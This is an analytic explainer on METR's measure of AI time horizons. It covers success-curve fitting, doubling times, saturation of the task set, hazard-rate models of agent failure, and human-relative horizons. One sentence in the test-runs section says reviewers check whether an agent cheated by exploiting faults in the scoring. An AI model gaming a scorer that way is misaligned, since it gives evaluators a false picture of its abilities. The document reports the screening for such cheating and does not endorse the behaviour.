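There is also no reason to assume the line stays straight beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become unusually flat or steep again. If it were flat between one week and one month, a model that reached one week would reach one month soon afterwards, and a forecast based on the earlier trend would give too late a date. A steep stretch would make the forecast date too early. Longer tasks with estimated human times can't settle this very well, because the estimates could just as easily cause a bend in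 the line.

### Why difficulty still isn't capability

Lewis's objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps would apply even if the relation between human time and difficulty were perfectly straight. A score on Nguyen and Fithian's scale measures how likely an AI is to pass tasks like METR's. Its steps are equal only in that each one multiplies the odds of passing by the same amount. Similarly, someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test scores 50% higher than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at maths.

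Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially largely because of how human working time varies with difficulty and ability. In his account, the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and a less able person needs a constant multiple of a more able person's time. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables is much slower at them than an adult, but most people wouldn't call the adult a hundred times better at arithmetic. If Lewis is right, an AI's horizon will keep doubling as the AI improves by equal steps of difficulty. He finds roughly this pattern in METR's data, where the horizon doubles about once for each extra 6% of the tasks completed.

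Reading the hours as amounts of capability also leads to strange conclusions. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models released a few months apart. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so on this reading one version update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He admits that the comparison may be unfair, because the estimates at the top of the range are very uncertain and the jump is much smaller at an 80% success rate. But any quantity that keeps doubling leads to the same result, since each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together.

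Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the oddity and turns the curve into a roughly straight line, but Lewis doesn't think that makes the logarithm the true scale of capability. Both scales rank the models the same way and fit the same data, and he knows of no theory of intelligence that would favour one of them, as thermodynamics favoured one scale for temperature.

He also suspects that some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the way METR combined its task sources. The SWAA tasks are roughly the easiest quarter of the set, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered them and moved on to HCAST. If HCAST tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than SWAA tasks do, steady improvement would look like a speed-up at that point. This is a conjecture, and the change also coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at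 length before answering, which could have caused a real acceleration.

Hours can still be a good measure of how much work an AI can take over. An employer who pays a freelancer by the hour saves twice as much by having an AI do a four-hour job as a two-hour job, regardless of their difficulty. Lewis allows that time may be the "real currency" of capability for this kind of reason. But a task can be converted into hours only if the people in the comparison could eventually do it. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If most never would have, METR's method gives the task either no length or the length of Einstein's attempt.

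## How success rates become a time horizon

Once every task has a length, METR runs an AI agent on the tasks, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% success. The statistics are fairly simple, but for the strongest models the result depends heavily on a few choices in the fit and on a few dozen long tasks.

### From test runs to a curve

METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main set several times, starting afresh each time, with limits on how long it can run and how much text it can use. METR describes six runs per task on its results page but gives eight as typical in a March 2026 note on its statistical methods. Each run is recorded as a pass or a fail after reviewers check whether the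 agent cheated, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and decide whether to change the score.

METR then fits a *success curve*, which gives the agent's chance of passing a task of any length. If *t* is the task length and *p* the chance of success, the curve is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The fit has to find two numbers for each agent, *h* and β. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

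*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length halves the odds if β is 1 and lowers them by about 30% if β is 0.5.

METR chooses the *h* and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families. The same curve then gives a horizon for any success rate:

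*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, which leaves *h*. At 80% it equals a quarter.

METR computes confidence intervals by repeating the fit on many resampled versions of the data. For each version, it randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs, all with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had used other tasks of the same kind.

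### GPT-5 as an example

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%.

Those two figures determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β must equal 4. β is therefore ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.81, which means each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. The curve implies a 90% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. It also gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so a model's horizon is well below the length of the longest task it can do.

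METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because one as short as 29 seconds is hard to measure properly. It would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and METR finds such tasks hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort a 99% horizon more than one at a lower success rate. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a scoring error, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

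METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In its January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR acknowledged that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate. If an agent starts passing a few more very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter length, so improvement on long tasks can lower the agent's 80% horizon.

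### What 50% and 80% mean for a user

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent always passes half of them and always fails the rest, or that it has a 50% chance of passing each one. METR found that GPT-5 was between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

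Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across all 26 AI models they studied. An AI's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's style of curve gave the right probabilities.

Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate might suggest. If an agent had an independent 50% chance on each attempt at every task, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. But if it always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, four attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success on a task picked at random. Retrying is also useful only if someone can recognise a successful attempt.

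The success rate a user needs depends mostly on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a programmer can check an agent's work in 15 minutes and does the job without the agent if it failed. On a 137-minute job with a 50% success rate, the programmer spends an average of about 84 minutes and saves 53. On a 25-minute job with an 80% success rate, the programmer spends an average of 20 minutes and saves only 5. Longer jobs usually take longer to check, which would narrow the gap between these savings, but an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using.

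An agent has to be much more reliable when its failures are hard to notice. A bank couldn't use an agent that left a security hole in one payment system out of five, so an 80% horizon is of very little use for judging how long a task the bank could safely hand over. Work like that requires a horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher, which METR can't measure well.

### The measured record

The oldest model in METR's record, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, has a horizon of a few seconds. By early 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and a year later it was about 12 hours. The table lists some of the main models in order of release, with 95% intervals in brackets. The TH1 and TH1.1 figures for the first five models come from METR's January 2026 comparison of the two task sets, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra.

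| Model | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 h (8.5–55) |

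METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when it changed the task set. Most of the changes in the table come from the new tasks and from chance differences between runs. METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with one version of the software and 78 with the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164.

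As of August 2026, METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models.

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope depends on the task set and on which models the line includes:

| Task set and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
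|---|---|---|
| TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| TH1.1 and TH2 combined | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR originally put the doubling time at about 7 months, and still rounds 196 days to that figure, although six and a half months would be closer. The later figure of about 4 months is the doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days. Roughly half of the difference comes from leaving out the models before 2023, which shortens the TH1 doubling time from 196 days to 165. The other half comes from the new tasks, which shorten it further, to 131 days.

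The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Some of the apparent acceleration from a doubling time of 7 months to one of 4 months is therefore due to the change in tasks rather than faster AI progress.

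Some of it probably does, because the doubling time also falls within a single task set. On TH1 alone, it drops from 196 days for all models to 109 days for models released since 2024. But the 109-day figure is fitted to few models from two years of releases, so one unusually high or low horizon can change it a lot.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues combined TH1.1 with the newer TH2 tasks and found a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 5-fold at the slow end of that interval and about 50-fold at the fast end.

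*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the longest horizon rose from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months after Opus 4.6, doubling every four months. Both horizons are rough estimates, but the pace is consistent with the fitted trend.

The doubling time summarises existing AI models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the TH1.1 results and finds that they match the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

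### What happens when the tasks run out

A test reaches *saturation* when its hardest tasks no longer separate the strongest systems. TH1.1 has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. If an agent passes most of them, it has too few failures on long tasks to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate of that point depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

This affects the upper end of the interval most. Claude Opus 4.5's upper bound was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1. The long tasks added in TH1.1 reduced that ratio to 2.3, but it was about 5.5 for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The lower bounds are more useful, because the agent's successes on long tasks are direct evidence that its horizon isn't short.

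By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the chart was least precise for the models that people most wanted to compare. The tests could support little more than a lower bound for Mythos Preview, and its interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. The horizons are therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap between the two models, though a task-by-task comparison might still separate them.

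### How the fit changes the answer

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. This is probably why Lewis used a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is lower than the 320 in the table.

After correcting the mistake, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would matter. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model, because its horizon was closest to the end of the task set:

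| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
| Give all models the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is the strangest, because a better record lowers the model's 50% horizon by three hours. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting these unlikely failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% crossing toward longer tasks, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. Without the short failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls to 9 hours while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over 2 hours.

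Giving all models the same slope limits this problem, because one model's odd failures can't flatten its own curve. METR tested its alternatives by leaving out a family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The shared slope gave the best predictions. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, it also beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. A shared slope fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so both must grow at the same rate.

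The correction for noise deals with errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliner times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, some tasks rank among the longest only because somebody overestimated their length, and an agent that passes them gets credit for more hours than it should. METR corrects for this by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. METR warns against relying on the exact result, and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%. A cruder check, which counts every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%.

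The private-task result shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, and a model might have seen them in training. Removing the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because the model did so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR also found no sign that the model had memorised them, and noted that it is unusually good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. The high scores therefore look legitimate, but a horizon that drops by nearly five hours when a few tasks are removed is not a precise measure of general software skill.

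Even the lowest figure in the table is just inside the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks, which the interval already allows for, a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But most of the alternative curves lower the 50% horizon, so "about 12 hours" is more likely to be too high than too low. Most of the alternatives raise the 80% horizon.

The trend over time is less sensitive. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it to human time and found that the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's horizons. They suggest that METR's method may track ability even where its conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

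### Beating people instead of passing half the time

A time horizon is measured at a fixed success rate, whereas Ngo's definition of t-AGI compares a system with human experts. A system could fail most day-long tasks and still be a 1-day AGI if most experts, given a day for each task, did worse. People also succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a fixed success rate can make AI look further behind people than it is.

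METR sets a task's length at roughly the median time people take when they succeed, so about half of the people who eventually succeed at a one-hour task take more than an hour. If a quarter of all attempts also fail outright, only about 38% of people finish within the hour. An agent that passes half of such tasks would do better than people under Ngo's time limit, at least on tasks scored as pass or fail.

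A human-relative horizon tries to measure this directly. It is the task length at which an AI's success curve meets the baseliners' curve. On shorter tasks the AI is more likely to succeed, and on longer ones the person is. If the AI's horizon and slope are *h* and β, and the people's are *H* and *B*, the two curves meet at

ln *t* = (β ln *h* − *B* ln *H*)/(β − *B*)

For Claude Opus 4.5, this gave a time horizon of 444 billion minutes, the figure in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. That is about 3.7 million years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

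The number is so large because the calculation divides by the difference between two slopes, and Opus 4.5's slope was almost the same as the baseliners'. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.60, and people have a horizon of 90 minutes. If the people's slope is 0.50, the curves meet at a task length of about one working year. If it is 0.55, they meet at about 1,400 working years, and if it is 0.57, at more than 20 million. No plausible set of baseline data could measure the slope precisely enough to choose between these answers.

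Moreover, both the AI and the person would almost always fail at the meeting point. In the example with a slope of 0.55, each would succeed about once in 2,800 attempts, so their equal performance would be of no use to anyone who wanted the work done.

A flat slope can also come from mistakes on easy tasks. One commenter suspected that the result had more to do with Opus 4.5's surprisingly poor performance on some tasks well below its horizon. The post's writer agreed that the model was a bit less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks, but noted that it still beat the baseliners on them. If the commenter is right, failures on short tasks helped raise the estimate to 444 billion minutes.

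The writer warned against reading too much into the figure and didn't claim that Claude was as good as a human programmer. METR's baseliners didn't have especially strong incentives to succeed, and better-motivated people might do much better. If people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9. That change moved the post's estimate of when AI would catch up with people only from early to late 2026, because a horizon that is about to become infinite passes through intermediate values quickly.

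So the post's broader argument doesn't depend on the 444 billion. If people's own success rate falls on longer tasks, an AI doesn't need a 50% success rate on month-long tasks to match them, and METR's horizons understate how quickly it is catching up. But it is hard to know how people would do on tasks that long. The commenter asked what it would mean for someone to have a 50% chance of succeeding at a year-long task, and whether the person who failed could have done it in ten years. The writer replied that such tasks might be more like proving a tricky theorem than like a year of routine programming, but METR has no baseliners' results for either kind.

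## The constant-hazard model of failure on long tasks

METR's success curve shows how often an agent fails at each task length, but it doesn't explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent may have the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. These minutes are measured in the human expert's time, as in METR's task lengths.

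### One half-life per agent

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live and machines run. In the simplest case the hazard rate is constant, as in radioactive decay. A radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years is as likely to decay in the next minute as an atom of the same isotope that formed this morning.

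To get a constant hazard for an AI agent, suppose a task consists of many small steps, each of which would take a person *d* minutes. The agent gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a single failed step ruins the whole task. A task of *t* minutes has *t*/*d* steps, so the agent completes it with probability *q*^(*t*/*d*). If *h* is the length at which this probability is one half, then

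*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of success. The 50% time horizon is therefore the agent's *half-life*. GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes corresponds to a hazard of about 0.5% per human minute.

The steps can differ in length, because in this model the chance of success depends only on the total time a human would need. One 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks are all equally hard to complete. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't do two days' work at the same success rate just by repeating the process.

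The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Using METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it.

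Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others. His curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two, so he thought the simpler one should be the default. In his model, if the hazard rate halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in the same time, which would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons had been growing at the same pace.

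### Predicted and measured 80% horizons

The easiest prediction to check is that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% one.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 231 min | about 70 min |

Ord, who had the data in the first row, considered the difference within the margin of error. Even for GPT-5, METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted 44 minutes. But the prediction is too high in every row, and it was also too high across METR's first set of models. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies they should be about three times shorter.

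Errors in the human times partly explain why the half-life model's prediction for Opus 4.6 was so far off. After METR corrected for them, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 27 minutes, still nearly twice the corrected figure of 1 hour 16 minutes.

The constant-hazard model fits very short tasks poorly. An agent with a 12-hour half-life should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts, but METR finds that strong AI models fail such tasks more often than that kind of curve predicts. The fit is also poor between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. With a constant hazard, an agent that passes 90% of two-minute tasks would pass only 21% of thirty-minute tasks.

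### Tasks an agent always or never completes

GPT-5's repeated runs fit a single half-life less well than any of the horizons do. If its failures were random, with the same hazard on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% to 7% of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. In METR's tests, GPT-5 passed every run or failed every run on about two thirds of these tasks.

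So tasks of the same length must differ greatly in how hard they are for the agent. Suppose two tasks each take a person two hours, and the agent passes one 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Its half-life would be about 27 hours on the first and 28 minutes on the second. The hazard could still be constant within each task, but no single half-life would describe the agent.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. He pointed out that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the combined curve will look as though the hazard falls, even when it is constant within each task.

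### A hazard that falls as the task goes on

The other way to get a flatter curve is for the hazard itself to fall. Newborn babies are at much greater risk than children who have survived infancy, and an agent might similarly be most likely to fail early, for instance by misunderstanding the instructions. Hamilton (2026) tested this idea on METR's data with the Weibull curve, which statisticians commonly use when risk changes over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

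*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. At a κ of 0.6, the hazard two hours into a task is 24% lower than after one hour.

Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every AI model he tested, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no clear trend. For METR's human baseliners, κ was about 0.37, so their success rate falls much more slowly on long tasks than the models' does.

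In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton was probably right that agents don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone hadn't persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would have explained this perfectly, but the model's estimated κ was much like that of other AI models.

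Human success rates fall more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's 2025 paper gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and the discrepancy is much larger than the paper suggests. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 predicts 22%.

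An AI with the same 90-minute horizon and a κ of 0.6 would succeed on about 9% of 12-hour tasks. On five-minute tasks, however, it would succeed 88% of the time, compared with 79% for people. A lower κ therefore helps only on tasks longer than the horizon.

The human curve may be flatter because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, as Ord and Hamilton both suggest. But it also combines people of different ability and tasks of different difficulty, and either kind of variety would flatten it. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out that the people were also tested differently, with an eight-hour limit, and somebody who runs out of time hasn't necessarily made an error. The limit would lower success on the longest tasks, so it can't explain why the curve is so flat, but it does make the curve a poor measure of how often people make fatal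 mistakes.

### Easy and hard tasks on one curve

An invented example shows how a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard. At every task length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task. The last column shows an agent with a single half-life of 1.5 hours, which gives the same 50% horizon.

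| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 98% | 71% | 84% | 89% |
| 1 h | 92% | 25% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.5 h | 88% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 h | 50% | about 0% | 25% | 2% |

The mixed curve is lower on short tasks, because the hard ones already cause failures there, and much higher on long tasks, where nearly all the successes come from the easy group. Its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, or 0.22 of its 50% horizon. This ratio is close to those METR measures, even though every task in the example has a constant hazard.

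Hamilton's fits can't rule this out. Survival analysis normally uses the time at which each patient died or each machine broke down, whereas METR's curve uses only whether each run passed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of constant hazards would produce exactly METR's curve. By that test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 could both have a constant hazard on every task. Tasks whose hazards *rise* can produce the same curve if they differ enough from one another. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the roughly 0.6 that Ord took as typical of AI agents.

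Ord changed his mind because κ was below 1 for every model, but that result would be expected if all the models took the same varied set of tasks. It is good evidence against each agent having a single half-life, though it is almost no evidence about how the risk of failure changes during a task.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task gives information that the curve lacks. In the two-group example, an agent passes half of all 90-minute tasks. If those tasks were all alike, it would pass a task twice in two attempts 25% of the time. With the mixture, it does so 39% of the time, because it usually passes the easy tasks both times.

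Zhao turned this into a test of whether the hazard is constant. If it is, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, since both require two hours without a fatal error. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, passing a one-hour task twice should be as likely as passing a single task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equally likely single task should be shorter than two hours.

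Zhao applied the test to pairs of runs from different batches, since a technical fault could make runs that started together fail together. For GPT-5 on METR's TH1.1 tasks, passing a task twice was about as hard as passing one 1.4 times as long, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.8. For Opus 4.6, the factor was about 1.5, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.1, so a constant hazard, which would give a factor of 2, remains possible. A falling hazard would give a factor above 2, but no model in the TH1 or TH1.1 data had an interval entirely above 2.

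For the strongest models, these results lean towards a rising hazard, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. On the older TH1 tasks, all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 2. The newer data is less clear. Only three of the five leading models with enough runs for the test had such intervals, and none of ten models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks with measured human times.

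Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the horizon at which an agent passes four runs out of four. This horizon was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one in both datasets, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

A factor below 2 could mean that each error makes the next more likely. It could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time, so that tasks quickly go from well within an agent's abilities to well beyond them as they get longer. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because it never includes the same task at two lengths. The second seems at least as plausible, given how many tasks GPT-5 always or never completed. If an agent always passed or always failed each task, passing twice would be no harder than passing once and the factor would be 1, even if errors didn't make further errors more likely.

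### From 50% to 99%

These models give fairly similar predictions around the 50% horizon, where most of the evidence is, but very different ones for highly reliable performance. The table below extends the 50% and 80% horizons measured for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 to 99%. The constant-hazard row uses only the 50% horizon, while the other two curves pass through both points.

| Curve | GPT-5, doublings from 50% to 99% | GPT-5, 99% horizon | Opus 4.6, doublings from 50% to 99% | Opus 4.6, 99% horizon |
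|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 2 min | 6.1 | 10 min |
| METR's logistic curve | 8.1 | 29 s | 11.2 | 19 s |
| Weibull curve | 9.2 | 14 s | 12.6 | 7 s |

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If horizons double every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the constant-hazard model predicts that AI will do 12-hour tasks with 99% reliability about two years after Opus 4.6, while the Weibull curve predicts more than four years.

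In the lower two rows, Opus 4.6 also has a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5, which is hard to believe for a model so much better at long tasks. The two sets of figures use different task sets, and a few stray failures on easy tasks can distort either curve, so neither number is a good basis for deciding what to delegate.

The data doesn't strongly favour either the Weibull or the logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve was the better fit for seven AI models and the logistic curve for seven. The two also did similarly well when METR tested them on task families it had left out of the fit. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He notes that in Hamilton's fits, its 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. That gap is wider than in the table, where both curves have to pass through the same two points.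 He calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

It matters a great deal to users whether the curve is flat because the hazard falls or because tasks differ. In the two-group example, the agent's 80% horizon is 20 minutes on a random task but more than two and a half hours on the easy group, so a user who could recognise the easy tasks in advance could safely hand over much longer ones without any improvement in the AI. If every task were alike and the hazard simply fell, there would be no easy tasks to pick out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that variation in difficulty also matters a lot in METR's data, where the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to a random one.

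Adding more tasks like the current ones would settle the 99% question only slowly. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably unrelated, to distinguish the curves at failure rates of around one in ten thousand. He also doubts that failures on very short tasks would reveal much about failures on long ones.

Finding out how the hazard changes within a task would take a different experiment. Zhao recommends cutting the same long task off at several points and running the agent many times on each version. Suppose an agent gets through the first hour of a job in 80% of runs. With a constant hazard, it should get through the first two hours in 64% of them. A κ of 0.6 would give 71%, and a hazard that rose in proportion to the time elapsed would give 41%. Differences between tasks couldn't explain a departure from 64%, because every run would be on the same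 job.

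## Coherence and recovery from errors over long tasks

In Ord's constant-hazard model, a single error ruins the task. People make mistakes all day and still finish the job, because they notice most of them and fix them. An agent that could do the same would find long tasks much easier in any subject. If task length mainly tests abilities like this one, the length of the tasks a system can complete is some evidence of how general it is.

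### Ngo's reasons for using length

Ngo briefly gave his reasons in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* and called them intuitions. He thinks coherence over time, meaning steadily pursuing a goal over a long period, is a very hard problem because people still struggle with it, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. One commenter doubted this argument because humans have been capable of abstract thinking for only about 50,000 years. That leaves evolution little time to improve how well people carry out complex plans, so their trouble with long projects is weak evidence that such projects are hard for AI.

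Another of his reasons is specific to language models. The longer a model acts, the less its situation resembles its training data. After four hundred commands, an agent may have written most of the files and notes it is working with, in a combination nobody has written before.

His remaining reasons concern training. Practice on long tasks takes more computing power and more calendar time, so developers can't gather as many examples. A model could do 8,640 ten-second exercises in the time it needs for one day-long exercise.

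Task length doesn't separate more capable people from less capable ones the way it separates AI systems. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), points out that teenagers regularly publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. A poor programmer writes bad programs whether they are short or long. People also tend to do better on a hard task when METR gives them more time, whereas the AI systems of early 2025 reached a point where extra time stopped helping.

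### Whether long tasks need long training

The claim about computing power depends on Cotra's "horizon length", which she defined as the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. This might be about a second for predicting the next word but years for running a company, because the results of a decision take that long to appear.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities to estimate the computation needed for training:

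training computation = *F* × *H* × *N*

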